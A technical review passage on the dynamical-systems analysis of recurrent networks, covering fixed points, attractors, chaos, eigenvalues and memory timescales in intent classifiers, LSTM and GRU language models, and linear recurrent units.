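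They measured dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance in the hidden states. It varied with embedding size and hidden size, and for every embedding size they tried, networks of some hidden size solved the task with fewer than six dimensions and no loss of accuracy. In a later paper, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, they report that networks with 20 hidden units needed four components with vanilla or GRU cells and five with LSTM cells. If six directions shared the variance equally, five would explain only 83 percent, so these states do not form a regular simplex. However, the components below the cutoff may still affect the output. These networks are also much smaller than those of Aitken and colleagues, which could be why their size affected the result.

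The fixed points differed more from the earlier findings. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues searched for them from over 25,000 starting states, with zero input, and required q to be below 10⁻⁸. They defined q slightly differently, as half the squared distance the state moves in one step.

| Network | Embedding and hidden size | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
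|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 10 and 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla | 16 and 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 and 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 and 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks has a stable point for each of the seven intents, and the larger GRU has only three. Yet the states at the ends of the sentences form seven distinct clusters. Each cluster lies close to the direction of the readout vector for its intent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.96. The classification must therefore depend on where the state is when the sentence ends rather than where it would eventually settle. The requests are short, so the state may have little time to settle. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that the saddles form a hierarchy that trajectories pass through, but they leave the role of the fixed points and their basins to future work. The fixed points explain less about these networks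 than they did about the flip-flop.

The 2026 paper repeats the analysis on ATIS, a set of 5,871 questions about air travel. The questions cover 26 intents, but only 16 occur in both the training and test data, and almost three quarters of the questions belong to one intent, "flight". A GRU with 64 hidden units reached 93.7 percent accuracy on the 16 intents, compared with about 71 percent for always answering "flight". Nine components explained 95 percent of the variance, fewer than the 15 dimensions of a full simplex. The paper doesn't give the number of fixed points for this network.

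The common intents form separate clusters, as on SNIPS, but most of the rare ones overlap in a single dense region. "Meal", with six training examples, has an F1 score of zero. (F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right.) Questions about flight numbers also score poorly, with an F1 of 0.40, even though they form a reasonably distinct cluster. Their readout vector is poorly aligned with that cluster, with a cosine similarity of 0.57. Questions about aircraft lie closer on average to another intent's cluster than to their own, but their readout vector is well aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, and their F1 score is 0.71. These three intents have only six to nine test questions each, so the exact scores mean little. But measuring cluster position and readout alignment separately helps explain errors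 that can't be seen in a single accuracy figure.

The count of nine dimensions is harder to interpret because rare intents contribute little variance. A 95 percent variance cutoff can therefore drop the directions that distinguish them, just as the main components of the sentiment GRU left out the effects of modifiers. The paper also measured cluster overlap after this cutoff, so some rare intents may be better separated in the full state than in these measurements. Their low F1 scores show, however, that the network did not use any such separation well.

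### Does dimension depend on the number of units?

In the networks that Aitken and colleagues studied, the attractor's dimension grew with the number of quantities the task required the network to store, and having hundreds of units did not make the attractor more complicated. A classifier with many thousands of units might therefore still have an attractor that a person can describe, provided it has only a few classes.

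The intent-detection results show that this is not a strict rule, and measurements of dimension can also mislead. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) reports simulations of recurrent networks that sort sequences of length T, a task with T − 1 dimensions. The rank of a network's recurrent weights, which limits how many independent directions the recurrence can use, had to reach T − 1 for full accuracy, regardless of the number of neurons. But the number of linear dimensions the activity occupied grew in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the task. A surface with few dimensions can curve through many directions, and principal component analysis counts all of them. A high count in a large model would therefore not prove that the model stores many quantities.

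The N − 1 result gives no useful upper bound on dimension for a language model. Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need a simplex with 49,999 dimensions. A regular simplex fits only if the number of classes is at most the dimension of the state plus one, and language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) also states this condition. Alcala and colleagues worked out the best arrangements in d dimensions for between d + 2 and 2d classes, and in these no two class directions are less than 90 degrees apart. With more than 2d classes, some pair must be less than 90 degrees apart.

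Classes also account for little of the variation in a language model's hidden states. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) grouped the hidden states of 14 transformers by the token that came next in the text, then sorted those tokens into ten categories. Excluding one model with degenerate geometry, differences between categories made up 4 to 12 percent of the variance, while differences among contexts followed by the same token made up 79 to 91 percent. These shares changed little between models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Describing the states by class would therefore omit most of the variation. These models are not recurrent, but they perform the same prediction task as recurrent language models.

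A recurrent language model needs to store whatever in the past text helps predict the rest, as *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) notes for a network that predicts as well as possible. The number of dimensions this takes can grow slowly if the text has independent parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated tokens from five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional latent state. Tracking all combinations jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. A small transformer used about ten, and versions with room for all 242 gave similar results. But Shai and colleagues chose the number of processes, and nobody has a comparable number for English.

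Aitken and colleagues state that language modeling and translation "cannot be solved by a pure integration mechanism", one that only adds up evidence. A translator has to produce the right words in the right order, and a running total does not preserve order.

Four of the same researchers then turned to translation. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, did not base this analysis on fixed points. They wrote each hidden state as a sum of three parts:

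h_t = μ_t + χ_x + Δh_t

Here μ_t is the average state at position t, χ_x is the average remaining contribution of the current word x, and Δh_t is the remainder. On a toy task that replaced each word with a fixed counterpart, μ_t and χ_x together described the encoder well in networks with attention, which gives the decoder access to every encoder state. The χ_x vectors for N input words pointed to the corners of a simplex with N − 1 dimensions.

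In a recurrent network with attention, subtracting μ_t removed only 8 percent of the variance among the states for a given word in English-to-French translation, compared with 90 percent on an artificial command language. In a network with attention but no recurrence, it removed 25 percent, compared with 95 percent on the command language. A recurrent network without attention has to keep everything it needs from earlier words in its state, so Δh_t contains much of the important information. The researchers found that their method gave little insight into this kind of network even on the command language, and they left the network out of the translation experiments.

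## LSTM and GRU language models, from 228 units to 7 billion parameters

A language model predicts a word at every step, so its state has to carry grammar, topic and recent wording all at once. Holding the input at zero to search for fixed points did little harm in the sentiment networks, but it can give badly misleading results in a language model.

### Chaotic without input, stable on real text

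Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, trained an LSTM with 228 units on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about a million words. They then set the input to zero and ran the network from two starting states that differed by at most 10⁻⁷ in each entry. The network behaved chaotically, in that the trajectories stayed close for a while and then separated completely, and neither settled into a repeating pattern over the 1,600 steps they plotted.

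When two copies of the same network started from states that were far apart and received the same real text, their trajectories instead merged after about 70 steps. That figure is rough because Laurent and von Brecht plotted only one unit and one pair of starting states.

Both results are possible because the Jacobian depends on the input. If two nearby states receive the same words, the gap δ between them changes as

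δ_t ≈ J(h_{t-1}, x_t) ⋯ J(h_1, x_2) J(h_0, x_1) δ_0

This product stretches some directions when the inputs are zeros but shrinks them when the inputs are words. The average growth rates of such products are called Lyapunov exponents, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work that uses these exponents to measure how much information a recurrent network keeps.

A fixed-point search at zero input would therefore have been misleading. It would have found unstable points, suggesting that the network amplifies small differences between states, whereas on real text even large differences disappear. This also limits the network's memory. Once 70 shared words have brought two states together, nothing before those words can affect the predictions. Laurent and von Brecht trained with gradients that reached back only 35 steps, so training did little to directly encourage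 longer memory.

To find out whether the chaos was useful, they built a network that cannot be chaotic at zero input:

h_t = θ_t ⊙ tanh(h_{t-1}) + η_t ⊙ tanh(W x_t)

The gates θ_t and η_t lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the previous state and the current word. When the input is zero, the second term disappears. Since |tanh(h)| is never larger than |h|, and θ_t stays below some number less than 1, every entry of the state then shrinks to zero, so zero is the only attractor.

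This network predicts words about as well as an LSTM. Perplexity, the usual measure, is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. With 5 million parameters each, the chaos-free network had a test perplexity of 106.3 and the LSTM 105.1. With 50 million parameters and dropout, a method that reduces overfitting, the figures were 72.2 and 71.8. Chaos at zero input therefore does not explain why an LSTM is a good language model.

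A zero-input analysis of the chaos-free network is easy but explains very little. At the fixed point h = 0, the Jacobian is diagonal with entries σ(b_θ), where σ is the sigmoid function and b_θ is the bias of the gate θ. Each unit's time constant is therefore 1/|ln σ(b_θ)|, or about 3.2 steps at the initial bias of 1 that Laurent and von Brecht used. The time constant measures how quickly a unit fades without input, but not which words activate the unit or how words open and close its gate.

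The eigenvalues also provide little information about the effect of depth. Laurent and von Brecht gave a two-layer version 1,000 words followed by zeros. The slowest units in the first layer held information for 10 to 20 steps, and those in the second for about 100. The second layer holds information longer partly because it keeps receiving the first layer's fading output, and it may also have learned larger values of θ. In their bound on the decay, each added layer contributes a factor of 1 + k after k steps. That factor comes from the connections between layers, which don't affect the eigenvalues.

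### Models that generate their own input

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a vanilla recurrent network and an LSTM, each with 300 hidden units, on the text of *Anna Karenina*, and found no chaos at any stage of training. But they tested the networks only on zero input and on their own output, never on real text. With zero input, every run ended at a single fixed point. When each network received its own most probable word as its next input, every run ended in a cycle. After 40 passes through the training data, the average cycle was 101 words long for the vanilla network and 4,018 for the LSTM.

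The zero-input results conflict with those of Laurent and von Brecht. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou suggest that chaos needs special weights, and they reproduced it with such weights. This could explain the earlier paper's two-unit examples, which had randomly drawn weights, but not its 228-unit LSTM, which was trained in the ordinary way. The two papers' trained LSTMs differed in size, corpus and training method, and neither paper isolates the cause of the conflict. Training on text doesn't directly constrain what a network does at zero input, so it isn't surprising that two working language models behave differently there.

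The cycles in generated text, by contrast, are compatible with the merging that Laurent and von Brecht saw on real text. When a network's output becomes its next input, two copies that produce the same word also receive the same word next. If shared input brings their states closer together, the copies can separate only when a small remaining difference changes which word is most probable. Once a series of words begins to repeat, it can drive the state into a matching cycle.

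Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, studied a larger LSTM, with 800 units, trained on about 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text. At successive stages of training, they plotted bifurcation diagrams, which show the states a network keeps visiting after its initial motion has died away. When they held the input constant, the LSTM sometimes converged to a fixed point and sometimes became periodic or chaotic. When they fed the LSTM its own most probable word at each step, they found chaotic attractors, whereas Vakilipourtakalou and Mou had found cycles. The two results may be closer than they seem, because a cycle of 4,000 words would look much like chaos unless the plot covered many thousands of steps. Either way, few generated texts would be long enough for the difference to matter.

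They compared this LSTM with a "stable" one, whose parameters they kept in a range where the update is contractive:

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ L ‖h − h′‖, with L < 1

A contractive network has exactly one fixed point for each constant input, and every state converges to it. The contractive LSTM had a test perplexity of 118.8, against 99.2 for the ordinary LSTM. The restriction does some harm, but a network that can't store anything in separate attractors still predicts words fairly well. The harm was much greater on an artificial task in which the networks had to report the order of two symbols that appeared near the start of a sequence. On sequences of 200 steps, the ordinary LSTM was always right, while the contractive one scored 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On shorter versions of this task, the ordinary LSTM acquired additional fixed points during training.

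Ribeiro and colleagues also tested an orthogonal recurrent network, whose recurrent weight matrix always has eigenvalues of magnitude 1. The table compares the networks under each kind of input.

| Network | Zero or constant input | Its own most probable words | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 228 units (Laurent and von Brecht) | Chaotic at zero | Not tested | Distant states merge after about 70 steps |
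| LSTM, 300 units (Vakilipourtakalou and Mou) | One fixed point at zero | Cycles, 4,018 words on average | Not tested |
| LSTM, 800 units (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Fixed point, cycle or chaos | Chaotic | Not tested |
| Stable LSTM, 800 units (Ribeiro and colleagues) | One fixed point | Cycles, usually after more than 600 tokens | Not tested |
| Orthogonal network, 800 units (Ribeiro and colleagues) | One fixed point | Cycles, sometimes within 100 tokens | Not tested |

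The stable LSTM shows why each kind of input needs its own analysis. It has a single fixed point for any constant input, but it goes through cycles when it generates text, because feeding its output back as input creates a new dynamical system. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason contractive models work as well as they do, since they can have attractors during generation that they lacked during training.

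### Time constants measured on text

Other researchers explained parts of LSTM language models without looking for fixed points. In *Multi-Timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) calculated each unit's time constant T from its forget gate. At zero input, and ignoring feedback from the hidden state, the gate is constant at σ(b_f), where b_f is its bias. T is then 1/|ln σ(b_f)|, as in the chaos-free network. For trained networks, they replaced σ(b_f) with the gate's average value over a set of test sequences of real text.

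They also worked out what distribution of time constants a language model should have. The statistical dependence between two words in a text falls off roughly as a power of the distance between them, t^(−d). A single unit's memory decays exponentially, which is eventually much faster. But a population of units can approximate a power law if their time constants T follow an inverse gamma distribution with shape d and scale 1, because the average of e^(−t/T) over that distribution is exactly (t + 1)^(−d).

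The time constants of a three-layer LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank fit this family of distributions well, with a shape of 1.4. In the fitted distribution, only about 3 percent of units have time constants above 10 words, and about one in 800 is above 100. As a control, Mahto and colleagues trained the same architecture on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before it, and the time constants clustered around half a step. The distribution therefore depends on the statistics of the text, not just on the architecture.

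Fixing the gate biases to give a suitable spread of time constants lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 61.40 to 59.69, with the largest gains on rare words. In this modified network, removing the units with time constants of 20 to 300 steps did the most damage to predictions of rare words, and removing the fastest units did the most to predictions of the most common words. A unit's time constant roughly predicts which words it helps predict, but not what information it holds.

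An average gate value can also hide sudden forgetting. Suppose a gate is at 0.99 for 19 words and drops to 0.01 on the twentieth. Its average is 0.941, which gives a time constant of 16.4 words. But the fraction of the content that survives is the product of the gate values, which is less than 1 percent after the 20 words. An exponential decay to the same level over 20 words would have a time constant of 4.2 words.

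Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring forgetting directly. They took an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, and gave it 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". They then replaced the first part with unrelated text, kept the second part, and recorded how many words each unit's activity took to return halfway to its original course. This repeated Laurent and von Brecht's experiment with two starting states, but for every unit in the second layer and with starting states produced by real text.

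About 70 percent of the units had a timescale below 3 words, and only about 13 percent had one above 7. When a full stop replaced the ", and", most timescales dropped to nearly zero. A unit's memory therefore depends on its input, and no single time constant fully describes it.

Long-timescale units tended to have more strong connections to the gates of other units. Chien and colleagues identified nine densely connected "controller" units and ten "integrator" units with long timescales. Removing the controllers made predictions worse throughout a sentence, while removing the integrators affected only predictions of the last words. A GRU and a smaller LSTM also had few long-timescale units but no link between timescale and connectivity, so that link may be specific to one network.

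### Single units for sentiment and grammatical number

Researchers could identify what a few units did. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on its final value classified IMDB movie reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 or −1 during generation, the network wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively, although some of the negative ones contained praise.

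The unit resembles the line attractor of the sentiment classifiers, except that the line lies along a single unit instead of across many. However, Radford and colleagues didn't examine the dynamics, and there is some reason to doubt that the unit held sentiment for long. The model did relatively less well on longer documents, and Radford and colleagues suspected that it gave most weight to the last few sentences.

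Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, explained a memory in more detail. They asked how the LSTM that Chien and colleagues later used can tell that "the boys near the car" needs "greet" and not "greets". They set each unit to zero in turn and found two with an exceptional effect. Zeroing one reduced accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun from 92 to 48 percent, about chance. Zeroing the other reduced accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun from 87.2 to 54.2 percent.

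When the network reads the subject, each unit's forget gate clears the old content and its input gate admits the new. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "car" can't overwrite "boys". At the verb, the output gate releases the stored value. In the Jacobian, the factor linking the unit's old content to its new content is near 0 at the subject and near 1 afterwards. A linearization at zero input gives only one value for this factor, so it misses the change that the mechanism depends on.

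This also helps explain the short timescale of about 3 words that Chien and colleagues measured for both number units. They split their sentences at ", and", after which a new clause often introduces a new subject, which clears the unit.

The explanation covers only the harder sentences. In short ones such as "the boy greets the guy", removing either number unit did not hurt performance, because many other units also carry grammatical number. Those other units track the number of the most recent noun, so they fail when another noun comes between subject and verb. Lakretz and colleagues also identified a unit that tracks embedded phrases and connects strongly to the number units. The explanation is as much a circuit explanation as a dynamical one, because it identifies specific units and the connections between them.

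### LSTMs and GRUs with 7 billion parameters

Transformers largely replaced LSTMs and GRUs in language modeling because they can process the words of a training text in parallel, whereas an LSTM has to process them one after another. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained modified LSTMs and GRUs in parallel, with up to 7 billion parameters.

Danieli and colleagues' method finds the hidden states for a whole text in parallel by solving a series of linear approximations. Three were enough in all their tests. The resulting models are competitive with other architectures of similar size that they trained on the same data. The LSTM variant had a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU variant 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a state-space model.

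Solving each approximation requires multiplying Jacobians, which would take far too much computation if they were full matrices. Danieli and colleagues therefore made all the recurrent weight matrices diagonal, so that each unit's next state depends only on the input and its own previous state. The feedforward layers between the recurrent layers combine information from different units.

This changes what a fixed-point search can find. Danieli and colleagues don't discuss fixed points, but they follow from the equations. With the standard sigmoid and tanh functions, one unit of the GRU variant has the update

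h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t-1} + z_t tanh(a_c r_t h_{t-1} + w_t)

Here z_t = σ(a_z h_{t-1} + u_t) and r_t = σ(a_r h_{t-1} + v_t) are the gates, the a's are the unit's own recurrent weights, and u_t, v_t and w_t depend only on the input. If the input is constant, setting h_t = h_{t-1} makes z_t cancel, which leaves one equation in one unknown:

h = tanh(a_c r(h) h + w)

In the language models, Danieli and colleagues limited the norm of the recurrent weights to 0.5, to prevent overflow on long sequences. No single weight can then exceed 0.5, and the slope s of the right-hand side lies between −0.5 and 0.5 wherever a fixed point could be. A curve that shallow crosses the line y = h exactly once. Each unit therefore has exactly one fixed point for each constant input. The eigenvalue there is

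λ = 1 − z(1 − s)

which always lies between −0.5 and 1, so the fixed point is stable. The same reasoning gives one stable fixed point for each unit of the LSTM variant, which has two state variables.

Finding a resting state, which needed hundreds of starting points in a small sentiment network, is now trivial. Each application of the right-hand side of the equation at least halves the error, so about 35 rounds give ten correct decimals. If one token repeats forever, the first layer settles, then the second, and so on through all 32 layers, so the whole model has one resting state per token. It has no saddles, competing attractors or boundaries between attractors.

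A unit can still have a long memory if its update gate is nearly closed. With z = 0.01 and s = 0.3, λ is 0.993 and the time constant is about 142 tokens. If z is small enough, the unit barely moves whatever its value, and a search for slow points would return a whole range of values. That could look like a line attractor, but it would show only that this input keeps the gate closed, and the next token could open it. Each such unit would add another dimension to the set of slow points.

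The fixed points therefore reveal little about how the model handles a text, because the restriction that made them easy to find also removed most of what they could explain. Almost everything of interest is in how the tokens set the gates and in the feedforward layers, which determine the input to each recurrent layer. In this respect, the 7-billion-parameter models resemble the much smaller chaos-free network of 2016.

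The restriction does make another measurement much easier. In the GRU variant, the derivative of a unit's next state with respect to its present state is a single number, so the effect of a disturbance within that unit after k tokens is, to first order, a product of k such numbers. The training method already calculates these numbers at every token of real text. If each recurrent layer has 4,096 units, the width of the rest of the 7-billion-parameter model, the model has about 131,000 units to measure this way. This would give a time constant for real input without the averaging problem in the older estimates, but it would not include effects that pass through other layers.

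A search for papers from 2025 onward found no fixed-point study of the ParaRNN models or of xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM for large language models. The closest result was *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, which studies sentence classifiers with a few dozen units. It describes their fixed-point structure only under constant input and leaves open how changing input affects it, which is most of what an analysis of a language model would have to explain.

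## Linear recurrent units: fixed points that can be written down

In the 7-billion-parameter LSTMs and GRUs, about 35 rounds of arithmetic were enough to find each unit's fixed point for a constant input. The linear recurrent unit, or LRU, makes even that unnecessary, because its recurrence contains no nonlinear function. Its update is

h_t = Λ h_{t-1} + B x_t

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers λ₁, …, λ_N, all with magnitude below 1. Each unit multiplies its old value by its own λ and adds a weighted sum of the inputs. As *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) points out, no unit's state affects any other unit in the same layer.

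### Why the recurrence became linear

In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) introduced the LRU to find out why S4 and related models did so well on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six long-sequence tasks. They started with a stack of six ordinary tanh recurrent layers, each followed by a nonlinear feedforward step, and changed one thing at a time.

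Removing the tanh raised accuracy from 43.9 to 50.4 percent on ListOps, which tests reasoning over nested lists, and from 87.2 to 89.1 percent on movie reviews read one byte at a time. The next change was to make the recurrent matrix diagonal. Almost every square matrix A equals PΛP⁻¹ for some diagonal Λ, so a diagonal linear layer with different input and output weights can do the same computation as one with a full recurrent matrix. On an image task, the diagonal version trained about eight times faster than a nonlinear one with a full matrix.

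To keep the network stable during training, they wrote each eigenvalue as λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ) and trained ν and θ, so the magnitude of λ, exp(−exp(ν)), is below 1 for any ν. Finally, they scaled each unit's input by a trainable factor that starts at √(1 − |λ|²). The formulas below treat that factor as part of B. Earlier versions had done no better than chance on PathX, whose sequences have about 16,000 steps. With these changes, the LRU scored 94.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for S4.

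### The fixed point and the path to it

Hold the input at x and set h_t = h_{t-1} = h*. The update becomes (I − Λ)h* = Bx, so

h* = (I − Λ)⁻¹ B x

The inverse exists because no λ equals 1, and since Λ is diagonal, the calculation is just one division per unit. Subtracting the equation for h* from the update gives

h_t − h* = Λᵗ (h_0 − h*)

so the state converges to h* from any starting point. This is a simple case of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Point RNNs*, use to design stable recurrent layers. The Jacobian is Λ everywhere, so the linearization is exact at any distance from the fixed point, and the gaps in the Hartman-Grobman theorem no longer matter.

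The magnitudes must be strictly below 1. Rusch and Rus (2024) built a linear layer from the equations of oscillating springs in *Oscillatory State-Space Models*, in two versions. One is damped, and its state converges to a steady value. The other preserves volumes in state space, so it can't draw all states toward a single point. Under constant input, its state keeps circling the fixed point, and its path always depends on where it started.

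A two-unit example shows how little the fixed point can matter in practice. Let λ₁ = 0.999 and λ₂ = 0.5, and suppose a token adds 1 to both units. Their resting values are 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and their time constants are about 1,000 steps and 1.4 steps. If the network starts at zero and receives this token repeatedly, the second unit reaches 1.998 after ten steps, while the first reaches only about 10. The first unit is at 632 after 1,000 steps and takes about 4,600 to come within 1 percent of its resting value.

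No ordinary text repeats a token 4,600 times. On real text, the slow unit never gets near a fixed point and acts as a running total, much like the line attractor in the sentiment networks. The fast unit moves halfway to the current token's fixed point, and then the next token sets a different one. The two cases fit one formula. Since B x_t = (I − Λ)h*(x_t), where h*(x_t) is the fixed point for token x_t, the state after a long text is

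h_t = Σ_k Λᵏ (I − Λ) h*(x_{t−k})

For a unit whose λ is real and positive, the weights (1 − λ)λᵏ add up to 1, so its state is a weighted average of the resting values of all the tokens so far, with the most recent weighted most heavily. Unlike the earlier fixed-point analyses, this description is exact when the input changes. But it only restates the update, and it does not explain why each token has its particular resting value.

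A complex λ also rotates the state. With a magnitude of 0.999 and an angle of π/10, the unit turns once every 20 steps. Its time constant is still about 1,000 steps, but its resting value for an input of 1 has a magnitude of only 3.2, because successive inputs are rotated by different angles and mostly cancel. The size of a fixed point therefore doesn't reliably indicate how long a unit retains its input. Initial angles also affected learning on PathX, where Orvieto and colleagues' network failed when the angles covered the full circle, even with the input scaling, and succeeded when they started between 0 and π/10.

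### One resting state for the whole stack

A second layer receives the output of a nonlinear map g, which combines the first layer's state with its input:

h²_t = Λ₂ h²_{t-1} + B₂ g(h¹_t, x_t)

Here the superscripts number the layers. If the token stays the same, the first layer converges to its fixed point h¹*, and because g is continuous, its output converges to g(h¹*, x). The natural candidate for the second layer's resting state is

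h²* = (I − Λ₂)⁻¹ B₂ g(h¹*, x)

Let e_t be the distance vector from h²_t to this point. It follows

e_t = Λ₂ e_{t-1} + B₂ [g(h¹_t, x) − g(h¹*, x)]

At each step, the old deviation shrinks by at least a fixed factor, and the only new source of error, the term in brackets, tends to zero. So e_t also tends to zero. The same reasoning then applies to the third layer and to each layer above it in turn.

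For each constant input, the whole stack therefore has exactly one resting state, whatever text came before. The flip-flop network stored three bits in eight attractors that all existed at the same input, and no stack of LRUs can do this. A slow unit can hold a bit for thousands of steps, but the bit decays a little at every step and the recurrence does not restore it. This decay matters for the state-tracking tasks in a later section.

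### What the stack's eigenvalues leave out

The Jacobian of the two-layer system, with a semicolon between its rows, is

J = [ Λ₁, 0 ; B₂ G Λ₁, Λ₂ ]

where G is the derivative of g with respect to the first layer's state. Because this matrix is block-triangular,

det(J − λI) = det(Λ₁ − λI) det(Λ₂ − λI)

so the eigenvalues are just the diagonal entries of Λ₁ and Λ₂. G has dropped out. Training could replace g with a completely different function and leave every eigenvalue of the stack unchanged.

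A hypothetical sentiment model shows what this omits. Suppose a unit in the first layer has λ = 0.7 and receives 1 whenever "not" appears, so it holds a fading trace n of recent negations, with a time constant of 2.8 words. The map g takes the sentiment s of the current word and outputs s(1 − 2n). A unit in the second layer, with λ = 0.999, adds up these outputs. In "not bad", the trace is 0.7 when "bad" arrives with s = −1, so the phrase contributes −1 × (1 − 1.4) = +0.4. If the first unit instead responds to "very" and g outputs s(1 + n), "very bad" contributes −1.7. The two models have the same eigenvalues, 0.7 and 0.999, but the first reverses sentiment and the second strengthens it. It is unknown whether a trained LRU stack handles negation this way.

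The separate eigenvalues can even mislead about memory. Take one unit with λ₁ = 0.999 in the first layer and one with λ₂ = 0.5 in the second, and let c be the off-diagonal entry that connects them. If the connection stays fixed, disturbing the first unit by 1 moves the second, after k steps, by

c (λ₁ᵏ − λ₂ᵏ) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

This is close to 2c after ten steps and still 0.74c after 1,000. The effect lasts because the slow unit keeps feeding input to the fast one, much as the first layer did in Laurent and von Brecht's two-layer network.

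Orvieto and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the maps between layers can do so much. A linear recurrence can change the amplitude and phase of a sine wave but not its frequency. A nonlinear function such as ReLU spreads the signal to new frequencies, which the next recurrent layer can then scale and shift. They also draw on Koopman theory, in which a sufficiently regular nonlinear system becomes linear once enough functions of its state, possibly infinitely many, are treated as new variables. A wide feedforward network can supply such functions, though they leave open how many units this would take. By contrast, Movahedi and colleagues prove that a single diagonal layer can learn only linear filters of inputs that have each been transformed separately.

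Finding the fixed points of an LRU stack is therefore trivial at any width. Most of what needs explaining is in the feedforward maps between layers, which have no dynamics of their own.

### When the output becomes the input

The guarantee of one resting state requires an input that doesn't depend on the network's state, so it fails when a model generates text and its output becomes its next input, as it did for Ribeiro and colleagues' contractive LSTM.

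A single unit is enough to show the effect. Let h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t, and let the network output the token +1 when h is positive and −1 when h is negative. With a constant input of +1, every state converges to 2. If each output becomes the next input, a positive state keeps producing +1 and converges to 2, while a negative state keeps producing −1 and converges to −2. The network now has two attractors and stores one bit indefinitely. If the output rule is reversed, so that positive states produce −1 and negative states produce +1, the state settles into a cycle between 2/3 and −2/3.

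The eigenvalue is still 0.5 at both attractors, because a small change in h doesn't change the token. The two basins meet at h = 0, where the token switches, and a linearization at either attractor doesn't show this switch.

### What eigenvalues still show about memory

In a single LRU layer with readout matrix C, an input x from k steps ago contributes the real part of CΛᵏBx to the output. Because this holds for every text, the eigenvalues give exact decay rates, without the averaging over gates that complicated the LSTM estimates.

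Time constants do not show how much a layer can recall. A unit with a time constant of 1,000 steps stores only one complex number, rather than 1,000 tokens. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (Guan, Kubota and colleagues, 2025) quantifies recall with the memory function, which measures how well a linear readout of the current state can reconstruct a random input from τ steps ago. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for none. Its sum over all delays cannot exceed N, the number of state variables. A layer with 32 variables could in principle recall the last 32 inputs perfectly, or 320 inputs with a score of 0.1 each. The eigenvalues determine how the layer trades accuracy against the number of steps it can recall.

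Guan and colleagues also tested whether a network needs to learn its eigenvalues. They used S4D, a diagonal form of S4 closely related to the LRU, and trained everything except the eigenvalues, which they froze at their initial values. The table gives the best accuracy of six runs with one standard initialization.

| Long Range Arena task | Trained eigenvalues | Frozen eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
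| ListOps | 59.4% | 58.5% |
| Text | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| Retrieval | 86.3% | 90.6% |
| Image | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Pathfinder | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| PathX | 92.2% | 93.2% |

Freezing the eigenvalues improved results on four tasks and lowered them by about one point on the other two. The choice of eigenvalues still matters, since freezing randomly chosen ones reduced accuracy on the image task from 82.0 to 73.3 percent. But frozen eigenvalues are set before training, so they cannot contain anything the network learned. Guan and colleagues conclude that these models may learn mainly through their other parameters, and the weights between layers did change a great deal during training.

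Training often moves the eigenvalues when they are free to change. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) compared the eigenvalues of LRUs, S4, Mamba-2 and three kinds of attention before and after training on five tasks. To include attention, they rewrote it as a recurrence with a single eigenvalue that changes with the input. The LRUs' eigenvalues often moved away from their initial values, most clearly on ListOps and on images read pixel by pixel. On tasks that need long memory, the models that did well had many eigenvalues near 1.

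S4 and the LRU rarely placed eigenvalues near zero, and both did worse than attention at predicting the next token in Wikipedia text and at a recall task that requires retrieving specific earlier items. A fixed eigenvalue applies the same decay to every token, so these models can't keep one token and discard the next through the recurrence alone. This is a reason to let the decay depend on the input, as Mamba does. But the evidence is a correlation across a few models and tasks. Rickenbach and colleagues also warn that none of the models did well on ListOps, so the eigenvalues learned on it may not be those of a good solution. They say their analysis covers only single components, not the dynamics of a whole model.

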